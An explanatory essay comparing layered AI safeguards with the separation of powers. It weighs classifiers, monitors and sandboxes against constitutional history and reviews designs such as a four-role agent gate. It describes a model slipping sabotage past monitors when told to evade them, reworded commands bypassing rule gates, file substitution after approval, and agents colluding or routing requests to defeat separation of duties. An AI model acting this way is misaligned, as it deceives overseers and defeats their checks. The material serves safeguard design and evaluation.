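# Separation of Powers as a Model for Layered AI Safeguards

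## The layers around an AI model and the comparison with branches of government

AI companies usually surround the models they offer to the public with other programs and some people. Filters read what users type and what the model writes, monitoring programs track what the model does when it can act on a computer, and staff review what those programs flag. The policy model is the AI model that answers the user or proposes and takes actions. A layer is any component that can catch a harmful request, answer or action, including the policy model's own trained refusals, a fixed rule or a person.

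Some writers compare these layers to the branches of a government, which hold different powers and can block one another. The comparison suggests that if one layer fails, another will counteract the failure. Whether that happens depends on who built each layer, what information it receives, whether it can stop anything, and whether it fails on the same inputs as the other layers.

Developers make many of the layers much as they make the policy model. They take a base model, a network already trained on a very large body of text, and train it further for a particular job. One base model can yield many finished models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, describes filters of different sizes, all made from the Qwen3.5 series of base models.

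### A harmful request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to improve a method for producing a dangerous toxin. An input classifier may check the request first. This is a separate model that reads what goes into the policy model and can block it. It typically scores the request, and the operator chooses the score at which it blocks.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a simple layered safeguard in which a model called Jev scores requests to a chatbot for harmfulness. In the simplest arrangement, Jev blocks every request that scores 0.50 or more. A tiered arrangement blocks requests that score 0.90 or more and lets those below 0.30 through with no further check by Jev. For requests in between, the chatbot writes an answer and Jev scores it before the user sees it. Without Jev, the chatbot gave 774 answers that were not refusals. Under the tiered rule, Jev would have blocked the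 requests behind 481 of those answers and reviewed another 79 answers. The other 214 would have gone to the user unreviewed.

The chip company NVIDIA, in a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes input filters that can block a request or alter it, for example by rephrasing it or masking personal data.

If the request gets through, the policy model reads it and may refuse. Requests it doesn't refuse are left to the other layers. Models vary a good deal in how often they refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

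An output classifier reads the policy model's output and can block it. Timing matters because chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a check that runs separately may finish after the user has read the text. *Exstill* (2026) describes a classifier at the AI company Anthropic that scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and halts the reply as soon as the score crosses a threshold. The classifier's input also matters. Jev reviewed answers without the user's questions, and a paragraph of laboratory advice can look harmless when the question is missing.

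OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several such filters in a chain. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines where the reply falls in the company's list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. For some uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the policy model's internal activations, the numbers passing through its network. When these classifiers indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check examines it. In the last and slowest layer, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban the account, which may prevent further harmful answers but can't undo those already given.

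A layer can fail by letting a harmful case through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both for Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that this configuration refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, so it had a miss rate of 17.1% and a false alarm rate of 4.7%. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 33.8% and 1%. Astra, the newer model, missed about half as large a share of harmful requests but blocked more than four times as large a share of harmless ones. These rates count every unrefused answer equally, although SecureBio had noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers can differ considerably in risk.

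### A risky action by an agent

An agent is a policy model with tools that let it run commands, open files or send messages. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent finds the disk full and starts deleting a database that other people use. An input classifier would find nothing harmful in the user's request. An output classifier may also miss the deletion, since the agent's final message might say only that the folder is tidy.

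A monitor is a model that judges the policy model's proposed actions or its record of work. Researchers often call it a judge when it returns a verdict on a single case. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the conversation. It looks for problems such as unauthorised transfers of sensitive data or destructive changes that the user did not ask for. If it finds a severe problem, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then read an explanation and decide whether the agent should continue, so the customer acts as the human reviewer. When other software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, the monitor pages staff who can shut the work down.

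The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold actions for approval. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, so in the example the database might already be gone. A check placed in front of the tool would avoid this, though every command would have to wait for it. NVIDIA's framework has such a check, which filters each tool's inputs and outputs. Even a fixed rule against deleting anything outside the project folder would have protected the database.

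A second weakness of a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is that the agent writes that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI therefore treats the model's own good conduct as the main protection and the monitor as an addition.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can do |
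|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request, sometimes the earlier conversation | Block it, alter it, or send it for closer review |
| Policy model | The request, the conversation, results from tools | Refuse, or answer only the safe part |
| Output classifier | The reply, with or without the request | Halt or withhold the reply |
| Monitor | Actions, tool results, often the written reasoning | Warn, pause or end the task, call a person |
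| Fixed rule | One proposed command | Allow or block it |
| Human reviewer | What another layer has flagged, or an action awaiting approval | Approve, stop, restrict an account |

### The comparison with government

The constitutional model combines two ideas. Separation of powers assigns making laws, carrying them out, and judging cases under them to separate bodies with different members. Checks and balances let one body stop another. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers* (2016) gives the standard American examples: the president can veto a bill, the Senate can reject a nominee, the courts can review what the other two branches do, and Congress can remove a president or a judge. James Madison argued for this design on the grounds that each branch needs both the means and a motive to resist the others. *The Separation of Powers Doctrine*, another Congressional Research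 Service report, calls the combination a "hybrid doctrine" that makes the branches independent in some respects and interdependent in others.

A developer has reasons both to divide the work among components and to let one component block another. Dividing the work means that a mistake in training the policy model need not reappear in the filter that checks it. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". But a separate filter prevents nothing if it can only record what it finds. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues for combining the two measures because a language model can make things up or drift from its objective, and no component should be able to act on such an error on its own. In this design, AI agents propose actions, a rule engine decides on them, and a third component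 issues the permission that every action needs to run. If an agent proposes to reroute network traffic to raise sales, and a policy forbids routing changes during a software release, the rule engine refuses and the agent has to find another way.

Holden Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, listed "AI checks and balances" among the ways people might get safe results from AI systems that are not individually safe. Later writers took the comparison with government more literally, but they disagree about what corresponds to each branch. Chang (2025), in *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework*, treats the language model as the executive. In *AgentCity* (2026), AI agents legislate, software executes and humans adjudicate. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds legislation, adjudication and enforcement in successive stages of training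 a single model. Since the same three branches fit such different things, there is reason for some caution about how much the fit proves.

AI safeguards also differ from branches of government. American branches have their own electoral bases and resources, and strong incentives to guard their powers, whereas the company sets a classifier's threshold and can loosen it, as OpenAI does for vetted researchers. Constitutional checks also run in several directions, but in most AI stacks they run one way. The output classifier can stop the policy model, which has no veto over the classifier. Critics also object that very capable AI systems would collude if they were used to do the checking. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* replies that designers can prevent this by giving the systems different knowledge, situations, objectives and roles. The analogy gives a reason to expect that divided layers that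 check one another will be safer, but only evidence from actual cases can show whether they are.

### How much a second layer adds

Because every protection has gaps, safety engineers put several in a row, like slices of Swiss cheese, so that an accident happens only where the holes line up. They call this strategy defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates its appeal with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten will fail together only one time in ten billion if their failures are unrelated. But if they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of failure is still one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

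Real layers fall somewhere between. For two layers that judge the same cases, the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both let through, is

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the first and second layers. Their product, p₁·p₂, is the joint miss rate the pair would have if the layers were independent, meaning that their misses were statistically unrelated. The error correlation, φ (phi), is 0 when misses are unrelated and above 0 when the layers tend to miss the same cases. Each p(1−p) term is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and φ times the square root is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds p₁·p₂.

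If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first layer misses 100, and the second adds protection only by catching some of those.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Of the 100 that the first layer misses, the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

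A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect a combined rate of 1%, which is too low by a factor of almost five at φ = 0.4. The second layer would still cut the misses by more than half. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make the general point in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a second layer helps at any correlation, as long as it catches something the first lets through.

φ can reach 1 only when the two layers have equal miss rates, so a value well below 1 can still mean that the second layer adds nothing. For example, if the first layer misses 10%, the second misses 30%, and the second misses everything that the first misses, then φ is about 0.51. For two layers that each miss 10%, the same φ gives a joint miss rate of about 5.6%. The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that real stacks run in sequence, so a layer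 that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give one reason to expect φ to be above 0: the layers of a stack all operate on the same policy model. An input that pushes the model out of its usual refusing behaviour may also mislead a filter that relies on the model's own signals. They add that security writers commonly recommend stacking without having measured the correlation for any pair of safeguards.

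Adding layers can catch more harmful requests, but it can also block more harmless ones. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 2% when they block different requests and only 1% when they block the same ones. A developer would therefore want the layers to miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones, which is hard to achieve with two models.

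### Separate, independent, and able to stop an action

Descriptions of layered systems often run together three properties that a layer can have or lack separately.

Separation is easiest to see when the layers are different components. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted separately developed AI systems for writing code and for checking it: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly recommends several tiers of filter because a single one is a single point of failure. But its filters are all built on the same series of base models, so a prompt that gets past the small one may well get past the large one.

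Whether two layers fail on different cases is a statistical question that can't be settled by looking at an architecture diagram. Layers with different names and makers can share a common cause of failure, such as a base model, a training dataset or a forged document that both accept as genuine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes spreading safeguards over different mechanisms, models and organisations. This makes a low φ more likely, but someone still has to count the cases that both layers miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly insists that independence needs investigation and does not follow from the number of checks or institutions.

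The power to stop an action is a separate matter, and the same layer may have it in some settings but not others. OpenAI's monitor can pause an Astra task in Codex. Some API requests, however, carry no lasting identifier to link them into one conversation. The monitor still reads each of these requests and can alert the customer's security team, but it cannot pause anything. Even if it rarely missed a harmful request, the database would still be deleted unless someone on the security team acted in time.

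## A government whose branches belong to one party

The eighteenth-century writers who shaped the United States Constitution knew that one branch of government can be separate from another and still lack the power to stop it. They also worried that officials with that power might not want to use it.

### Why the theory divided powers, and why only partly

The French political writer Montesquieu set out the basic argument in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguished the power to make laws, the power to carry them out, and the power to judge crimes and disputes. He argued that a ruler or assembly that holds the first two can write oppressive laws and enforce them oppressively. A judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary power over people's lives, since he can change the law to fit the verdict he wants, and one who also commands the state's officers has the force to become an oppressor.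 The legal theorist Michel Troper notes that Montesquieu never used the expression "separation of powers", although he did write that there is no freedom unless the power to judge is separate from the other two.

Montesquieu also distinguished the right to make decisions from the right to cancel another power's decisions, which he called the right to prevent. In his account of the English constitution, the king was to take no part in debating bills but needed the right to reject them, because otherwise the legislature would soon strip him of his powers. Most AI layers can only prevent in this sense, as with an output classifier that can block an answer but doesn't write a better one.

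In Montesquieu's England, the hereditary king, the hereditary lords and the elected House of Commons had different interests to begin with. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2022) traces the idea of sharing government among different kinds of people to Aristotle, who thought that a mixture of rule by one, by the few and by the many might be the most moderate kind of government. The United States had no king or nobility, so its founders needed some other reason for one branch to resist another.

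The draft US constitution of 1787 mixed the three powers in several places. For instance, the president could veto laws, and the Senate would try impeachments. Critics objected that this broke Montesquieu's rule. Madison replied in *Federalist No. 47*, one of a series of essays urging the states to ratify the draft, that they had misread Montesquieu. The England that Montesquieu admired also mixed powers, since the king could reject bills and the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that the danger arises when the same people hold the whole power of two departments. He accepted that one department could have a partial share in another's work, and he found that no American state had kept its departments completely apart.

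Madison argued in *Federalist No. 48* that some overlap between branches is necessary, because a branch with no share in another's work cannot control it. He also doubted that written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", would be enough to keep the branches apart. Virginia's constitution declared its departments separate but left the governor and judges dependent on the legislature, which went on to decide matters that belonged to the courts. Pennsylvania's assembly passed bills without first printing them for the public, though the state constitution required it, and altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

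The Pennsylvania violations came to light because the state had a Council of Censors, an elected body that met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the government had followed the constitution. *Federalist No. 50* explains why this review did little good. Some of the council's leading members had served in the government during the years under review. The council split into two fixed parties that opposed each other on every vote, and Madison knew of no case in which its findings had changed what the legislature did. The council was a separate body with access to the record, but it shared the divisions of the bodies it reviewed and could not stop them.

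Madison's own solution, in *Federalist 51* (1788), began with appointments. Members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* explains that they also should not set one another's salaries, apart from a few specific cases. Madison made an exception for the appointment of judges, because their work needs special qualifications and he expected that permanent tenure would soon end any feeling of dependence on whoever had appointed them.

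Besides separate appointment, officials needed the legal means to defend their branch, such as the president's veto, and a personal motive to use them. Madison expected ambition to supply the motive, because an official whose own power depends on the powers of the office will resist anyone who tries to take them away. He also wanted the defence to be in proportion to the danger. Since he thought the legislature was the strongest branch, he wanted it split into two houses with different methods of election and principles of action.

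### What happens when one party holds several branches

Law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006) that political parties had undone the part of this design that depends on motive. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, the article attacked an orthodoxy familiar to junior high school students and caused controversy months before it appeared.

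A senator's chances of re-election, and of getting favoured laws passed, depend heavily on how the party is doing. If the president belongs to the same party, an investigation that embarrasses the president also hurts the senator, while a senator from the other party stands to gain from it. Both senators are as ambitious as Madison expected, but their ambition is tied to their party instead of the Senate. Whether Congress resists the president therefore depends largely on who won the last election, even though its legal powers stay the same. Varol (2017) points out that the weapons each branch holds against the others are no good if nobody uses them.

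Varol reports that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, presidential vetoes almost disappear and Congress hands more power to the executive. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings, all cases in which a Democratic Congress investigated a Republican administration. Republican majorities in the House impeached Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton, both Democrats, and Democratic majorities impeached Donald Trump twice.

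These cases fit the theory, but a list of famous episodes can't show how often Congress lets an abuse pass. A fall in vetoes is also ambiguous, since a president has less reason to veto bills that his own party wrote. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted more systematically and found that prominent investigations of the executive from 1946 to 1990 were about as common under unified government as under divided government. Levinson and Pildes can reply that parties were less united then. Southern conservatives sat in the same party as northern liberals, so members of a party did not necessarily share aims, and the effect should have grown as the parties moved further apart. Even with that reply, the strength of the effect must depend on how much the members of a party agree.

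Divided government also has drawbacks. Varol mentions stalled judicial nominations and budget stalemates. A party that gains from the president's failures has a reason to block his good proposals as well as his bad ones. In the terms used for AI layers, divided control may reduce misses but raise false alarms.

Several replies to Levinson and Pildes point to checks that don't require opposing parties, most obviously courts. In 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his White House tapes, and three of the eight justices who took part were his appointees. He couldn't remove them, which is what Madison had in mind when he made his exception for judges. Courts sometimes act even when the other two branches agree. Bowie and Renan (2022) argue in *The Separation-of-Powers Counterrevolution* that this is a mistake and that the elected branches should settle such questions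 between themselves. One of their case studies is the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel decisions by executive agencies. Presidents had signed many laws containing such vetoes before the Supreme Court struck the practice down in 1983.

Parties also disagree internally. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who concentrate on fights between the parties underestimate the fights within them. In 1937, for example, Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but it voted 70 to 20 to send Franklin Roosevelt's bill to add Supreme Court justices back to committee. Internal disagreement doesn't always strengthen the checks, however. In a draft of the same article, Elinson adds that a majority opposed to the president may be too divided to limit executive power. Whether one party controls both branches therefore predicts less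 about how well they check each other than Levinson and Pildes suggest.

A third reply accepts that parties matter but denies that this replaces the original theory. *Separation of Powers? Or Separation of Parties?* (2021), a discussion on the website The Constitutionalist, holds that members of Congress ought to protect the powers of Congress whoever is president. If they do so only against the other party, separation of powers has broken down. This view concerns how officials should behave, while Levinson and Pildes were describing how they do behave, so both can be right. A gloomier, more recent view, published on the constitutional law blog Balkinization (2026), is that the present system offers few ways to check a single party that controls the national government.

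The most useful generalisation for AI layers comes from comparative law, where Gardbaum argues in *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* that parties and voting systems can unite branches that a constitution separates, or divide those it joins. For example, coalition partners in a parliamentary government may watch one another closely even though the constitution does not separate them.

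### Checks inside one branch

A company's safeguards are more like offices within one branch than like Congress and the president, because the people who run them all answer to the same leadership. In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Neal Katyal dealt with that situation in government, where he thought Congress had stopped checking the president after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a companion piece, *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), he blamed party dynamics and an assertive executive, and said that Congress had passed either open-ended laws or none. Katyal argued that if Congress would not act, the executive branch should contain its own checks.

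Katyal's proposals relied mainly on the bureaucracy. He wanted agencies with overlapping responsibilities, so that more than one would review an important decision. If the State Department and the Defense Department both had to examine a plan for trying foreign prisoners, for example, diplomats could raise a treaty problem that military lawyers had overlooked. He wanted stronger protection for career civil servants, with the Foreign Service as one model, because staff who expect to outlast a president can more safely give unwelcome advice. He also wanted an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies, and regular reports to Congress. In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, Michaels similarly argues that the modern administrative state can restore the founders' design, as long as its internal counterweights are rivals and differ in kind.

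Katyal also considered objections, including one based on "Presidential Administration" (2001), in which Elena Kagan argued that presidential control makes agencies more effective and makes it clearer to voters whom to hold responsible. Central control has the same advantages in a company. If nobody could overrule a faulty classifier, for example, it would go on blocking harmless requests.

Internal checks also last only as long as the head of the branch tolerates them or the law protects them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

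### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Branches of government | Offices inside the executive | Layers built by one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Voters, in separate elections; the president and Senate for judges | The president for senior posts; hiring rules for career staff | The company |
| Who can remove or change them | Voters, or Congress by impeachment | The president, within legal limits | The company, at any time |
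| Motive to resist | Ambition, unless party loyalty outweighs it | Professional standards and job protection | None; the layer runs as its developer set it |
| Typical joint failure | Officials of one party choose not to act | Staff give way to the president | Layers fail to recognise the same harmful case |

A shared base model or dataset resembles a shared party because it can make components that look separate on a diagram behave alike. Unlike party members, filters can fail together without loyalty or an agreement. Suppose a developer makes two filters from one base model, and one harmful request in ten is in a language that was rare in the base model's training data. Each filter misses 55% of the harmful requests in that language and 5% of the others. Within each group, one filter's misses are independent of the other's.

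Of 1,000 harmful requests, each filter misses 100, made up of 55 in the rare language and 45 in the others. If the two filters were independent, about 10 requests would get past both. Here both filters miss about 30 of the rare-language requests (55% of 55%) and about 2 of the others. The joint miss rate is therefore about 3.25%, and φ is 0.25. In general, if a share c of harmful requests is hard for both filters, and each filter misses a proportion a of the hard requests and b of the rest, then

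P(both miss) − p² = c(1−c)(a−b)²

where p is each filter's overall miss rate. The left side is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds what independence would give. In the example it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5², or 0.0225. The excess grows with the square of the gap between a and b, so a weakness that both filters share does much more damage if it is severe.

The two filters in this example fail together because the same requests are hard for both, even though neither receives the other's verdict. Levinson and Pildes describe a different failure, in which members of Congress may recognise an abuse and still decline to act. They discuss giving the minority party more power to investigate, and in Germany a quarter of the members of parliament can demand an inquiry. That helps when someone has noticed a problem and wants to pursue it, but a filter that can't recognise a harmful request needs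 different training or different evidence.

The two cases also differ in timing. Unified party control usually lasts for years and affects almost everything that concerns the president. In the invented stack, the filters share a weakness only on requests in the rare language, so they may look independent on a test set that leaves that language out. An attacker who discovers the weakness can write every request in that language, and the joint miss rate for that attacker is about 30%.

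A classifier has no ambition, which is partly an advantage. Once its score crosses the threshold, the system blocks the reply even if that annoys a valuable customer, whereas a person with a veto might be unwilling to use it. But the classifier also does nothing to stop an engineer from raising the threshold because customers complain about false alarms. Any motive to defend the threshold has to come from people, such as safety staff whose careers don't depend on sales.

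Layers built by one company completely fail Madison's test for appointments. The company chooses every layer, pays for it and can retrain it or switch it off, and no layer has anything like a judge's tenure. The layers are less independent than Katyal's civil servants, who can at least resign, complain to Congress or go to court. An outside auditor might supply some independence, provided that the company can't dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding. Central control does have the benefit that a developer who finds a pattern in a filter's misses can retrain the filter, while a president can't rebuild a Senate that performs badly.

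Much of Madison's argument still applies despite these differences, because only part of it depends on ambition. His doubts about parchment barriers apply to a written instruction never to delete shared data. An agent may misread or ignore the instruction, so a separate program that blocks the command gives firmer protection. His case for partial overlap also holds, since a filter needs some control over the reply. His rule that the defence should match the danger suggests putting the strongest checks around the agents that can do the most damage. His two houses, with different methods of election and principles of action, correspond to layers that differ in how developers train them and how they work.

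Madison expected the parts of a government to defend themselves once properly arranged, because he could rely on each official to notice an encroachment and fight it. That expectation doesn't carry over to layered AI safeguards, where the developer has to find a layer's weaknesses by testing and then has to want to fix them.

### Four questions to ask of each layer

The history suggests four questions, which apply equally to a government office, a classifier and a person who approves an agent's commands.

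- Who builds the layer, and who can change it? This comes from Madison's concern with appointments, pay and tenure. For an AI layer, the answer should include the company and team responsible, the base model and the training data.
- What does the layer see? The Church Committee could investigate domestic spying only because it obtained secret records, and Katyal wanted agencies to report to Congress for a similar reason. For an AI layer, the answer should also say who produced the information.
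- Can the layer stop an action? Montesquieu's king could reject a bill before it became law, while the Council of Censors could only criticise laws already in force. If an AI layer acts only afterwards, it matters whether anyone can undo the harm.
- Does the layer fail on the same cases as the others? This is the question that Levinson and Pildes put to the branches of government. For AI layers, the answer is a measured joint miss rate, and good answers to the other three questions can't replace that measurement.

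## AI systems designed as separate departments

Some researchers have designed AI systems whose parts have the duties of government branches or departments. To keep each part to its role, some designs use a prompt, others use another model's verdict, and others use a program that the policy model can't alter. The most informative tests are of a design for agents that run commands on a computer, because its author counted how many attacks got through as barriers were added.

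### A legislature and a judiciary for text

*A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Chang, 2025) describes a system with three branches. The language model acts as the executive, and two components are added to it. DIKE, the legislature, sets ethical guardrails, and ERIS, the judiciary, interprets them in context. The framework focuses on the emotional tone of text, based on the psychological theory that people who manage their emotions do less harm.

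To prepare DIKE, GPT-4 rewrites a set of documents at several emotional intensities on a seven-step scale from −1 to +1. The system extracts the main emotions from each version and uses the resulting patterns to classify new text.

DIKE makes an initial decision about whether a new text is acceptable, then defends it. ERIS argues against the decision, considering the customs of the user's culture, and a separate scoring method weighs the arguments. A setting that controls how sharply the two sides disagree starts at 90% and falls by a fifth after each round. The debate ends when the setting drops below 10%, which takes about ten rounds unless the operator sets a lower limit. The labels fit this procedure loosely, since DIKE rules on individual texts as a judge would, and ERIS acts more like opposing counsel.

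In one of Chang's examples, a sentence says it is normal for men to greet friends with a kiss on both cheeks. DIKE flags the sentence as inappropriate without accounting for the user's location. ERIS corrects this false alarm by adding the context that the user is in France, where the greeting is standard, and the system approves the sentence with a note about the custom.

In another example, the system rewrites a hostile sentence about immigrants in calmer language. The new version includes the claim that more than 500,000 people entered the country without documentation in the past year, a figure not in the original sentence as Chang quotes it. Neither rules about tone nor knowledge of local customs provides a way to check such a number.

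Chang tested the framework in two studies using 9,700 love letters. In one, DIKE gave a more complex account of how emotions relate to behaviour than GPT-4 did unaided. In the other, DIKE and ERIS reviewed texts together, and 5% of cases went to a person. Neither study measures how often the two components are wrong about the same text, and love letters poorly represent harmful requests.

Chang calls the three branches independent, but the debate procedure only gives DIKE and ERIS opposite sides to argue. It doesn't require them to run on different base models. If the same model plays both parts, its factual errors will probably appear in both arguments.

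### Agents that write their rules as software

*AgentCity* deals with agents that belong to different owners, so no single company can retrain them all or write all their prompts. The agents vote on rules and publish them as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain, where anyone can read them. Software then carries out the work under those contracts. The human owners adjudicate, and they bear any sanctions for their own agents' conduct.

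Access controls in the contracts enforce the division. Agents can set budgets and deadlines, but only people can change the foundational contracts, which hold the fixed limits and the rules for evaluating agents. If the people responsible ignore a warning, the software automatically freezes suspicious work. The design's weak point may be a small group of agents that the designers supply, one of which translates agreed rules into code. Contracts limit what these agents may do, but the design still relies on trusting them, and a translation mistake would end up in the software that everyone else depends on.

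*AgentCity* describes a preregistered experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. It examines whether the agents divide up the work, govern themselves and serve their owners' goals. The experiment is useful for judging cooperation, but it does not measure how often a harmful action gets past both the software and the people.

### Four roles between an agent and its computer

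*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) starts from the financial control rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. The design takes its name from the Three Departments of imperial China, in which a Secretariat drafted orders, a Chancellery reviewed them and a Department of State Affairs carried them out. Jing treats this history as inspiration and claims no security benefit from the analogy.

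Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. Four roles handle the request.

- The planner drafts the action. It can submit an ordinary text command or a structured request, which is a form with separate fields for the operation and the exact file location.
- The policy gate applies 17 written rules and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or ask a person. If nobody answers in time, the request counts as denied.
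- The executor runs the action, after checking the approval again.
- The auditor reads the log at intervals and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is an ordinary program with no language model. The gate, its rules and the log are in a part of the computer that the agent can't write to. Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, or that someone has taken control of it by planting instructions in text it reads.

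Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. The gate computes a digest of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. An early version checked only the agent's description of its intent, so an agent could get approval for one file and then substitute another. In a live test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. After Jing added the digest check, none of them ran. A later version let an agent reuse an old approval and stopped only 77.8% of the attempts until Jing made approvals single-use.

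Those were two of four defects in the software. Jing found all four by running the benchmark rather than by reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the gate reject every request of certain kinds. This looked like strictness in the overall figures, and a developer who counted only blocked attacks would have seen it as an improvement.

Much like Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, the auditor can't stop an action, and its usefulness depends on the log. When programs wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared with two programs and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns, which made writes take about 4.5 times as long.

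### How much each barrier stopped

Jing's benchmark contains 313 cases. In 54 of them the agent does ordinary work, and in 74 it attempts something plainly dangerous, such as deleting protected files. Another 122 are bypass attacks, which express a forbidden action in an unusual way so that the rules won't recognise it. The rest involve tampering after approval (31 cases) or a broken component, such as a missing rule file (32 cases). Five of the bypass attacks were so garbled that the computer could not have run them, so the main comparison uses the other 117.

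Jing tested eight versions of the system. Five of them show how the protection built up.

| Version | Bypass attacks permitted, out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's commands run directly | 115 | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full four-role design | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, with a second check of the file before it runs | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

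Another version accepted only structured requests and permitted 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of the attacks fitted that format.

The second check of the file raised the share of tampering attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to bypass attacks, which don't involve changing a file after approval, so a test set of only bypass attacks would not have shown its benefit.

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes from the sandbox, which limits where a program can write on the disk. The gate checks the text of a command, but the same file location can be written in many ways. The sandbox acts later, when the program tries to change the file, so the wording no longer matters. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the rest of the system had let through. To calculate the error correlation φ, one would also need to know how many of the attacks that the gate blocked would have got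 past the sandbox alone.

This gain comes more from the operating system than from the four departments. Jing says so, and reports results with and without the sandbox to avoid crediting the design with it.

The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the bypass attacks against a copy of the real system, and 66 of them gave a usable test of the sandbox. Five of those 66 took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The close match between the two rates may be luck, because none of these five attacks were among the five that took effect in the simulation, and the simulated rate for the same 66 attacks was only 3.0%. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to which attacks succeed.

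Comparing runs with the real sandbox on and off gives firmer evidence. In 88 pairs of runs, 45 attacks that the sandbox had refused went ahead once Jing removed it, and no attack changed in the other direction. The real runs also exposed a gap that did not appear in the simulation. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only when the file was on the same disk volume, so one attack silently deleted a decoy file on a different volume.

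The simulated system also denied 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks. Five of those only read files, which the real sandbox permits, so six of the 54 (11.1%) were wrongly denied. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.2% to 22.2%.

All six false alarms came from the sandbox, and the gate wrongly denied nothing. The gate's rules allow the agent to write in its workspace and in a temporary area, while the sandbox allows writing only in the folder where the session is running, so a task the gate approved could still fail. The two layers catch different attacks because they work differently, but their different boundaries only add false alarms. Jing recommends making the boundaries match.

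All these figures are best treated as provisional. The paper is a preprint, and its only author, Jing, is an independent researcher who designed both the defences and the attacks. Jing fixed the set of cases before testing any version, so they could not be adjusted to suit the results, but an attacker who studied the system might find other ways past the defences. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

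The tests also leave out agents that work together. Separation of duties assumes that the requester and the approver are different, but Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can get around this by passing requests through one another. A gate made of fixed rules avoids this problem, but the problem returns when the gate requires approval and another agent is allowed to give it.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

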